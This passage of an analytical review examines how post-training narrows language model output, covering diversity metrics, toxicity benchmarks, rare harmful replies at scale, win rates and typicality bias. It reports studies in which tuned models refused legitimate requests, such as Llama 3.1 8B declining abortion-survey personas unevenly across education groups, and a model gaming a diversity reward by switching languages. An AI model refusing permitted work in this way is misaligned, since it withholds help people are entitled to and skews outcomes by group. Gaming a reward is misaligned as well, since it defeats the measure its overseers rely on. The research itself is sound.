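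With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant's greeting, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Olmo 3 7B called time a thief in 85% of cases, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76%. On average across the topics, the greeting produced the most uniform answers in all three models. The effect was weaker for some topics. For example, Llama's most common image for nostalgia, a time machine, appeared in only 30% of its answers.

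All three prompts asked for a metaphor, so the task was already clear, and the greeting must have narrowed the output by reducing the variety of metaphors. One plausible reason is that poems, sermons and novels all contain metaphors, and an assistant's greeting makes these sources less likely. The kinds of text that remain likely usually compare time to a river or a thief.

The base models already favored a few answers, which complicates the objection that post-training destroys variety. The narrowing could still be harmful, because the metaphors that became rarer did answer the request. The comparison included no quality ratings, so it can't show that the river metaphor was better than the ones it replaced.

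Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the five topics or the images most often used for them. One metaphor still clearly dominated the model's output for four of the five topics. After the researchers added one example comparing time to a sandwich, a river was still the most common metaphor for time, at 48%. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, since five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor were enough to teach it to the model. Developers' training sets are also far larger than theirs.

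Earlier assistants may be partly responsible for the narrow answers. The three base models are recent enough that their training text could include many replies written by tuned models. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its training text may have included more instruction-like material. If so, the greeting partly brings out patterns that other models learned in post-training.

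The choice of examples also affected the answers. When the researchers replaced the familiar metaphors with ones drawn from nature, the answers shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. Less common examples made the answers somewhat more varied. Examples hint at the desired answer as well as the task, so it is hard to write a prompt that specifies only the task.

### Where in a response the narrowing happens

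Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing at the level of tokens. They define the branching factor for responses of $N$ tokens as

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right),$$

where the entropy $H$ uses natural logarithms. A model with $B$ equally likely choices at every step would have the same total entropy. In the Llama models they tested, post-training typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The largest cuts came at the beginning of a response, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2.

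A large early gap fits the mixture account, but uncertainty about the kind of document is too small to explain the whole reduction. Halving the branching factor removes one bit per token, or 200 bits over a 200-token response. Uncertainty among four kinds of document can account for at most 2 of those bits, and uncertainty among a million kinds for at most about 20. Nearly all of the reduction must come from narrower continuations, either because an assistant's answers are a narrow kind of document or because post-training narrows them further. Much of the reduction may be only in wording, since two phrasings of the same idea count as different in the branching factor.

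The branching factor also tends to fall as a response goes on, in both base and tuned models. Yang and colleagues saw this even when the prompt was a random string. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A decline during a response is therefore weak evidence that the model has settled on a kind of document.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a few words could produce the narrowing. They had Llama-3-70B, a base model, write most of each answer, but a much smaller tuned model supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly, though it fell more slowly on multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers take this as support for the idea that post-training steers a model towards stylistic words such as "Sure", which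 lead to a narrow range of continuations already present in the base model.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate such words. The small model could supply any word, and it supplied words exactly where the base model's choices were most open. If its first word for the bakery were "Sourdough", that would also narrow the rest of the response, but by choosing part of the answer.

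## Rare harmful outputs and the scale of use

A repetition loop or an off-task reply wastes a little of one user's time, and the user can try again, but a reply that encourages suicide or explains how to make a poison can do harm that a later reply can't undo. Such replies are rare, but the total harm they do depends on how many replies a model writes as well as how often it fails.

A hypothetical assistant that writes 100 million replies a day, with one in 100,000 seriously harmful, would produce 1,000 seriously harmful replies every day. But if raters scored every reply from 1 to 10, those 1,000 would lower the average by less than 0.0001 points. A test of 1,000 replies would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

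ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). When it had about 800 million, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts these groups at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These are rough counts of vulnerable users, not harmful replies, but they show how many people a rare failure could reach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update that taught the model to calm such conversations and suggest professional help. By OpenAI's own count, the update reduced replies that fell short of its standard by 65 to 80%.

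Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to close the gap between small tests and heavy use. They define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a sampled reply shows some specified bad behaviour. If $p_i$ is that probability for query $i$, the chance of at least one bad reply to $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

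If every $p_i$ is one in 100,000, this probability is about 1% for 1,000 queries and 63% for 100,000. In practice, a few queries often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the highest probabilities in a small test and used them to predict the risk in a larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Most of their experiments used a stand-in for harm, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence.

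They also found that a query the model nearly always refuses can still have a small chance of producing something useful to an attacker. Removing those unlikely outputs narrows the output distribution, which is clearly desirable here. But a narrow distribution isn't safe in itself, because a model that gives everyone the same harmful reply to a prompt harms everyone who sends that prompt.

### Measuring toxic text

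Toxic language is easier to count than serious harm, so researchers have measured it more often. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had five base models continue each first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and counted those scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

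The second figure is higher than the risk from a single continuation because it covers 25 attempts. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, a rate of about 2.7% per continuation would produce it, since $1 - 0.973^{25} \approx 0.5$. The prompts are not equally risky, so the true average is higher. Gehman and colleagues also included far more toxic sentences than a random sample of the web would contain. The classifier agreed with their own judgements of GPT-2's text only 80% of the time.

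Ouyang and colleagues used the same prompts in 2022 to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its tuned successor. When the prompt asked for a safe and respectful reply, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction it had no advantage, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Post-training had made the model better at doing what the prompt asked. The least toxic version had learned only by imitation, and raters liked its replies least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that many of those replies were very short or degenerate.

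More recent tuned models differ from their base versions even without such an instruction. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested two pairs of models with the following toxicity rates:

| Model | Non-toxic prompts: base | Non-toxic prompts: tuned | Toxic prompts: base | Toxic prompts: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 2.6% | 98.8% | 62.8% |
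| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 4.7% | 99.5% | 79.3% |

These percentages are probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply. The paper describes them as average toxicity scores, but Llama's average on toxic prompts would then be higher than its expected maximum score of 0.84, which is impossible. If so, post-training reduced unprovoked toxicity by roughly 80 to 90%, but reduced toxicity following a toxic prompt by only 20 to 36%.

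Other stress tests also find that models still produce a lot of harmful output. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four tuned models gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of prompts designed to provoke them. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an early Google model, argues that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be very problematic for applications.

Toxicity scores also measure harm imperfectly. They would be low for polite instructions for making chlorine gas and high for an insult from a character in a novel. The figures show that post-training can remove a common kind of bad output, but they provide little evidence about failures that occur once in 100,000 replies.

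### Unequal losses

Premise 2 of the quality-control argument is that post-training removes mostly text that no user wants. This premise is unnecessary where serious harm is possible. A user who misses one good poem usually gets another, but someone who follows dangerous advice may be injured or killed. Narrowing can therefore be worthwhile even if it removes far more good outputs than harmful ones.

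Suppose that training removes harmful replies that made up a share $h$ of all replies, each with an average cost $C$. It also removes good replies that made up a share $g$, with an average loss of $V$ each. The narrowing is worthwhile if

$$hC > gV.$$

In the invented example, $h$ is one in 100,000. If preventing those harmful replies also removes 2% of the good ones, the assistant loses 2,000 good replies for every harmful one it avoids. The trade is worthwhile if a harmful reply is more than 2,000 times as bad as the loss of a good one, which is easy to believe if the reply contributes to a death but not if it is a rude joke.

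$V$ depends on what the user gets instead. If the assistant refuses, the user loses the whole value of the reply. If it gives a different reply that is 99% as good, the user loses 1% of that value, and the harmful reply need only be 20 times as bad as losing a good reply outright. This favours training a model to give another helpful answer over training it to refuse.

The condition also limits how much narrowing the argument can justify. The first round of safety training may remove many harmful outputs and few good ones, while a later round does the reverse, so each round has to meet the condition separately. The argument doesn't support narrowing that prevents no harm, such as when five poems about coffee all contain the same phrase. Because the condition adds up gains and losses across all users, a policy can meet it even if one group bears most of the losses.

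### What goes missing with the harm

The objection is that safety training and filters also remove a lot of legitimate text. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) made an early case for a trade-off between safety and creativity. It compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 by having each invent customers and their reviews of a coffee machine connected to a smartwatch. The base model's customers came from many countries and covered all sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types. The tuned model's customers were American, Chinese or occasionally Mexican, nearly all were women, and they covered only six types. The base model's reviews ranged from clearly negative to very positive, while almost all of the tuned model's were glowing.

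In a second experiment, both models continued the words "Grace Hopper was", about the American computer scientist. The tuned model's continuations fell into four clusters, which Mohammadi called *attractor states*, while the base model's were spread out. When he changed part of one continuation to "She was not", the tuned model soon returned to a familiar biography. He recommended base models for fiction and marketing, and tuned models where safety and consistency matter most.

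A negative review of a coffee machine is harmless and often useful, so some acceptable outputs did become rarer. But Mohammadi defined creativity as diversity and didn't rate the quality of the outputs. Llama 2's post-training rewarded both helpfulness and safety, so the comparison can't show that safety training caused the loss of diversity. If something else caused it, the argument about preventing harm doesn't justify it.

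Dark fiction is a more direct test. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading tuned models play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Other language models deducted points for every line that didn't fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The role-playing models had the most trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression.

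Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't test any base models, and a subtle villain may be harder to write. The raters were also language models, so they may share the weakness they were judging. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, scored 2.96, so the problem is worse in some models than in others.

There is evidence that reducing a model's toxicity can make it handle dialect worse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2. One method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before treatment, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With another method at its strongest setting,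 it was almost 400 times as high. Human raters found that the treated models often changed the subject when a prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes the same bias in measurement. After detoxification, automatic scores were still much higher for prompts in African American English, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both dialects. Some of what classifiers flag as toxic in varied text may therefore be ordinary dialect.

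Those methods differ from current post-training, but reward models may have a similar bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies, first in mainstream English and then automatically translated into African American English. On average, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often in the dialect. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt itself was in the dialect, so training with them would tend to remove dialect from a model's output. The evidence is weaker for text written by people, where slightly more of the models preferred the dialect than preferred mainstream English.

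Some tuned models also refuse legitimate requests. In one case in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, declined to explain how to find dating apps for casual sex. For *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers had models answer a survey on abortion in the role of 627 different people. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused at least once in three attempts for 17.1% of them, saying it couldn't create content that "promotes or condones abortion". No other model in the study refused. Llama refused for 61% of the characters who hadn't finished high school but only 4% of those with some college education, so anyone using it to simulate public opinion would have lost responses from some groups much more often than from others.

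Outright refusal now seems rare for at least one kind of sensitive subject. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries and 200 that nobody had challenged. The models refused in only 30 of 40,800 replies. Warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books. The models mentioned violence more often when discussing the unchallenged books, many of them classics with violent historical settings, so they weren't avoiding grim history. However, asking a model to discuss a disturbing book is an easier test than asking it to write one.

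### Aim and principle

Defenders of quality control can accept all of this and reply that a filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse is a bad application of a sound principle, which is to remove harmful outputs. In theory, training could remove those outputs and leave the relative odds of all the others unchanged.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give this reply some support. They argue that moderation systems judge a message by its words instead of by what it does. As a result, the systems flag harmless messages that contain alarming words and miss harmful ones that don't, such as a polite request to a child to keep a conversation secret. Making such a filter less sensitive silences fewer people but also protects fewer, and making it more sensitive does the opposite. A filter that recognised what messages do could reduce both errors,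 lowering $g$ without giving up any of $h$.

Banning words is an especially poor way to target harmful output. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and profanity, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. Training the model further on non-toxic text instead lowered it to 23%. The ban would also block every harmless use of those words.

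Safeguards can be made more precise in some cases. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier test of four hate-speech classifiers that handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only 18 to 40% of the cases in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves or their friends. They think the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but very few reclaimed slurs. More recently, OpenAI tested a safeguard that helps ChatGPT detect signs of danger spread across a conversation, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without it.

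Progress has been uneven, though. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar but harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. Whether narrowing a particular model's output is justified depends on how much good text is lost, which may be much more than a well-targeted method would remove.

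The same reply can be harmful to give one user and legitimate to give another. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, classes a request to define the lethal dose of morphine as safe to answer. A nurse and a person planning suicide could both ask it, and both would need the same number. Likewise, a convincing speech by a manipulator could be used by a novelist or a real manipulator. When context doesn't show which user is asking, no filter can separate the two, and the developer has to decide whether the harm to one user outweighs the value to all the others.

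## What raters' preference for tuned models shows

Preventing harm can justify narrower output only where harm is possible. For ordinary requests, the best-known evidence for post-training is that people like the results. In a typical test, raters see two models' responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons in which raters choose its response.

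### The InstructGPT comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues ran the classic comparison of tuned and untuned models in 2022. They tested the models on prompts from OpenAI customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the results cover requests where variety could matter.

The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Both models had 175 billion parameters. The raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

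The test had two possible biases. Many of the raters had also produced the training data, but a second group who had produced none of it had similar preferences. Customers had written the prompts for early versions of InstructGPT, but the results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3.

GPT-3 did better when the prompt began with examples of answered requests. To find good examples, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and the reward model was used to choose among their best attempts. InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%, plus or minus 4 points, against GPT-3 prompted with these examples.

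The fall from 85% to 71% gives a rough idea of how much InstructGPT gained by recognising the task. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to analyse pairwise choices, gives each competitor a strength and treats the difference in strength as the logarithm of the odds of winning. The two differences are

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 0.90.$$

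By this measure, the examples closed about half of the gap. The margins of error allow anything from about 28% to 64%.

The estimate of half may be too high for task recognition alone, because examples also show what a good answer looks like, and these were chosen for leading to the answers the reward model scored highest. The estimate may also be too low, since two hours of searching probably didn't find the best examples.

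Part of the remaining gap seems to come from better answers. Raters still preferred InstructGPT on prompts written for GPT-3, which already put the task in a form that suits a base model. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### A newer test with expert raters

The gap between base and tuned models was also large in a recent test with specialist raters. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) put 236 questions about language and literature to 17 models. Experts scored each answer from 0 to 2, guided by a reference answer from the question's author. On the 222 questions used for the main comparison, the base version of Ministral 3 14B earned 2.5% of the available marks and the tuned version 34.9%. The figures for DeepSeek V3 were 2.7% and 40.5%.

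These scores resemble the 85% comparison more than the 71% one, because the prompts contained no examples. One question was a request for a linguistic analysis of a sentence made of invented words, which could easily be the first item on a worksheet. The base models also had shorter output limits, and the experts could see which model had written each answer. The Ministral base model left 22 questions blank, but that explains little of the gap, because both base models still earned only 2.9% on the questions that every model answered.

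Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model's knowledge of language usable. Their results fit that conclusion, but the study didn't include a base model given examples to follow, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from post-training itself.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate combines two averages, one over responses and one over raters. For a prompt $x$ and two models $A$ and $B$, it is

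$$W(A,B) = \sum_{y,\,y'} A(y \mid x)\, B(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y'),$$

where $A(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $A$ gives response $y$, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. If $B$ stays fixed, each response from $A$ has its own chance of winning, and $A$'s win rate is the average of those chances. Whether the responses resemble one another doesn't enter into it.

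A model would get the highest possible win rate by always giving the response most likely to win. So a developer who chose between models by win rate alone would favour repetition whenever one response was even slightly more likely to win than the others.

Suppose model $A$ writes the same good story ten times, and model $B$ writes ten different stories that are each slightly weaker. If 60% of readers prefer $A$'s story to any given story from $B$, $A$'s win rate is 60%. It would be the same if $A$'s ten stories were all different but equally good.

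The 60% win rate is useful to a reader who wants one story, but a parent who wants a new bedtime story every night would soon prefer $B$ regardless of the win rate.

The win rate also doesn't show how many readers would prefer at least one of $B$'s ten stories to $A$'s. If $A$'s win rate is 60%, the same 40% of readers might prefer all ten of $B$'s stories, while the other 60% prefer none of them. But if each reader has a 40% chance of preferring each of $B$'s stories, independently of the others, the chance that a reader prefers at least one is $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or more than 99%.

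Raters can judge variety if they see several responses together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, define quality for each response and diversity for a group of responses to one prompt. In their first test, ten responses from the base version of Llama-3-8B fell into an average of 8.13 clusters of meaning, and their average score from a reward model was 1.28. Ten responses from the tuned version fell into an average of 2.58 clusters and had an average score of 7.62. Comparing single responses would show the difference in quality but not in variety.

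Wang and colleagues then asked four expert annotators to compare a tuned model with a hybrid that takes some words from the base model and others from the tuned one. On prompts from *NoveltyBench*, the annotators found the hybrid's responses more varied in 79% of comparisons and more creative in 80%. They also rated its quality higher, at an average of 4.04 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for the tuned model. On conversations with real users, the percentages were lower, at 64% for variety and 62% for creativity. The annotators often disagreed about which set of responses was more varied, so those percentages are approximate.

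The quality ratings are surprising because a reward model scored the two systems almost equally. Human raters evidently don't always prefer the narrower model, and automatic scores may not reflect raters' preferences.

Averaging over raters can also hide disagreement. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a study in which 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by expert writers with passages by AI models. When the models had only a prompt with examples, the trained readers favoured the human writing for quality by a factor of about eight, while the general readers favoured the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82. If each reader had cast one vote, the trained readers would have had about 5% of the votes, and the AI writing would have appeared to win.

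*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with the same split. AI writing came out ahead in two studies with average readers and behind in two with literary experts. None of this work compares base models with tuned ones, but it shows that a win rate for creative writing depends heavily on the raters.

### The poetry contests

West and Potts had people judge poems in three ways to separate preference from other qualities. They compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with two tuned versions of it, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. They randomly chose five four-line poems from each model on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

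For each topic, there was one contest for originality, one for pleasantness and one for overall preference, with 15 poems in each. Raters recruited online judged 60 random pairs per contest, or 720 pairs in all, and each task asked about only one of the three qualities. A version of the Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into rankings. The contests had the following winners:

| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
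|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won one contest for preference, but its poems usually ranked low, with a median of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. Raters could recognise original poems but, on average, didn't prefer them. Across all the poems, the average rank correlation with preference was 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality.

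The poems about sleep show how little repetition matters in this kind of contest. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems begin with "Softly", four of them with "Softly darkness". Two of the five won the contests for pleasantness and preference. Someone who read only one of them would have no reason to object to its opening. The most original poem about sleep, by the base model, begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which sounds more like an imitation of nineteenth-century verse than something new.

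The study is small, with each poem appearing in only eight comparisons per contest on average, so other raters could easily have changed its rank. If all the poems had been equally original, the base model would have had a one-in-three chance of winning each contest, but only about a 1% chance of winning all four. Its lack of wins for pleasantness is weaker evidence, since that would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The correlation of −0.08 is too close to zero to show that raters dislike originality.

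Even so, the contests make preference a weaker sign of quality. West and Potts suggest that developers who train on people's preferences may get writing that is more pleasant but less original. That would suit a greeting card, but a poet looking for an unexpected image would do better with some of the poems ranked near the bottom for preference.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues explain typicality bias with findings from psychology: people tend to like what they have seen before, and text that is easy to process seems truer and better to them. Apart from a noise term, the reward in their model for a response $y$ to a given prompt is

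$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log b(y).$$

Here $u(y)$ is the real usefulness of the response, and $b(y)$ is the probability a base model assigns to it, which stands for how typical it is. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful responses.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response with the higher probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

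When a response's relative typicality rose by one standard deviation, its odds of being chosen as the more helpful one were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above raised its chance of being chosen by 17 to 19 percentage points.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A base model will often give a low probability to a correct answer that is clumsy or badly organised, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

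Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This shows that the pattern is common, but these results are weaker evidence of bias because the pairs weren't matched for correctness. In one dataset, GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

A perfect reward model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would predict the raters' choices exactly, including their bias. The usual objective for preference training has a known solution. If training starts from the base model, the tuned model's probability for a response is proportional to $b(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the biased reward gives

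$$\pi^*(y) \propto b(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta},$$

where $\gamma$ is $1 + \alpha/\beta$.

The last factor is the same for equally useful responses, so only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative odds. Without the bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the odds are the same as in the base model. The bias raises $\gamma$ above 1, which makes common responses more common. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5.

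The formula gives the direction of the effect, but the estimates don't determine its size, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole response and the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token. For responses of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ would be about 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7.

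A small increase in $\gamma$ can still matter for long responses. If two equally useful responses have log-probabilities that differ by 0.1 per token, the bias at $\gamma = 1.03$ would raise the odds of the more typical one by roughly 77%. This clearly favours familiar responses, but the effect is much weaker than a collapse onto one answer.

Typicality bias is also unlikely to be the only cause of narrowing. The version of Olmo 3 with two teachers lost most of its semantic diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. The teachers may have passed on a bias from their own training, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can make a model's output more or less varied than the text it imitates, depending on the model and the dataset.

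### Better single responses

The preference results are good evidence for one part of the quality-control argument, that a user who reads one response will usually do better with the tuned model. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was too large to be explained only by a taste for familiar phrasing. The results provide much less evidence about premise 4, the claim that whatever else disappears is worth little.

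Suppose half of a base model's responses to a prompt are bad, and the other half are spread evenly over twenty equally good ideas. One tuned version drops the bad responses and keeps all twenty ideas. Another drops the bad responses and nineteen of the ideas. If raters always prefer a good response to a bad one and choose at random between two good ones, both versions beat the base model at the same rate:

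$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%.$$

The first version is purely quality control, while the second gives every user the same idea. The judge model preferred Olmo 3's tuned stories in more than 97% of comparisons, but that result has the same limitation. To tell the two versions apart, researchers have to exclude the bad responses and measure how much the good ones vary.

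## Measuring diversity among acceptable outputs only

Raw diversity can't show whether narrowing is good or bad, because random tokens would score highest. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem when they had three versions of Llama 3.1 write programs at a range of temperatures. The base model's programs were the most diverse by average distance between embeddings, even though very few of them ran.

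Reporting average quality alongside diversity helps, but the two figures don't show whether the varied responses are the good ones. Wang and colleagues drew ten base-model responses for each prompt, which fell into about eight clusters and had a low average quality score. That could mean eight usable answers of modest quality, or two good answers and six useless ones.

Combining a quality score with a diversity score fails if the diversity score counts only wording. In an experiment from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for good answers that also contained many distinct four-token sequences. The model often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or by remarking on how hard the problem was. On competition mathematics, it did worse than a model trained with no diversity reward.

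### Counting distinct valid outputs

Shypula and colleagues propose a measure they call *effective semantic diversity*. It needs two tests for each task. The first, $V(g)$, gives 1 if output $g$ is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The second, $S(g)$, gives the meaning of the output, so that two outputs count as the same if $S(g) = S(g')$. For $K$ outputs $g_1, \dots, g_K$ from one prompt, the score is

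$$\mathrm{Div}_{\mathrm{fixed}} = \frac{\big|\{S(g_k) : V(g_k) = 1\}\big|}{K}.$$

Diversity among acceptable outputs is the number of different meanings among them, divided by the total number of attempts. If a model suggests ten names for a bakery and the eight usable ones include only three different names, the score is 0.3. Ten copies of one good name score 0.1, and ten random strings score 0.

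Both tests have to suit the task. A different final answer to an arithmetic problem is usually an error, but a different ending to a story may be what the user wanted. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain et al., 2025) argues that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may come partly from researchers using the same definitions of diversity and quality for every task.

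The score also depends on the number of samples. Suppose a model can write only five different programs, all valid and equally likely. Ten samples contain about 4.5 of them on average, which gives a score of 0.45. Thirty samples contain nearly all five, but the score falls to 0.17.

This does no harm as long as every model gets the same number of attempts. It becomes a problem when researchers throw away the invalid programs and compare the rest, because the more reliable model has more programs left and a lower score for that reason alone. Shypula and colleagues therefore use a pairwise version for such comparisons:

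$$\mathrm{Div}_{\mathrm{pair}} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<k} d(g_j, g_k).$$

When all the outputs are valid, $d$ is 1 if two outputs differ in meaning and 0 if they don't, so the result estimates the chance that two outputs differ in meaning. For the model with five programs, its expected value is 0.8 at any sample size.

### Results for programs

Shypula and colleagues tested their measure mainly on computer code, because they could check a program's validity and meaning by running it, without a judge. They took problems from programming competitions and deleted the task, leaving only the form of the input, an example and the function's name. One prompt described up to 30 datasets of four real numbers each and left the model to decide what to compute from them. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 such prompts. A program was valid if it returned a value without an error on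 every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same values on all the tests.

The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 in several sizes, along with tuned versions from Meta and the Tulu series. Tulu is useful because some versions stopped after SFT, some went on to DPO and some finished with reinforcement learning. The researchers grouped the DPO and reinforcement learning versions as preference-tuned. They also varied the prompt, giving no examples, two examples, or two examples with a request to describe the program before writing it.

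*Cohen's d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and a value above 0.8 in either direction conventionally counts as large. Preference-tuned models were far less diverse than base models on the embedding measure (d = −2.29) but scored much higher on effective semantic diversity (d = 1.29). This means that in 32 attempts, they usually produced more programs that both worked and did something different.

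The ranking reverses once failed programs stop counting as variety, which supports the quality-control argument. But the gain came from writing more valid programs, and the valid ones were less varied. When Shypula and colleagues removed the invalid programs, preference-tuned models had less semantic diversity than SFT models (d = −1.31). The gap was very large for reinforcement learning (d = −3.12) and smaller for DPO (d = −0.71), where it just missed statistical significance.

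According to the paper's abstract, preference tuning reduces variety in form while preserving variety in meaning. That summary fits the full set of programs. Among the valid ones, however, preference-tuned models had about as much variety as SFT models in wording and code structure, and clearly less in what the programs did.

Requiring only that a program run is also a low standard of quality. A program that returns its input unchanged is valid, and programs that add 1 or 2 to the input count as two more distinct outputs, though few users would want any of them. The comparison also distinguished types of value, so a program that returned the whole number 4 would count as different from one that returned the decimal 4.0. To check the effect of such choices, the researchers repeated the experiment, accepting only lists of whole numbers with fewer than 1,000 entries. Tuned models still had much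 higher effective diversity than base models (d = 1.27), so differences in type don't explain the main result.

The comparison among valid programs leaves out base models, and comparing tuned models with base models matters most for premise 2. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended writing in Khmer, comes closer to that comparison. It had base and tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen answer questions in Japanese and kept the answers that passed a filter. For each question, it then drew equal numbers of accepted answers from both versions, up to 40, and repeated the draw 100 times. The tuned versions had more answers accepted, but in these equal-sized samples their answers contained fewer distinct three-unit sequences of text and covered less of the wording in a separate set of answers.

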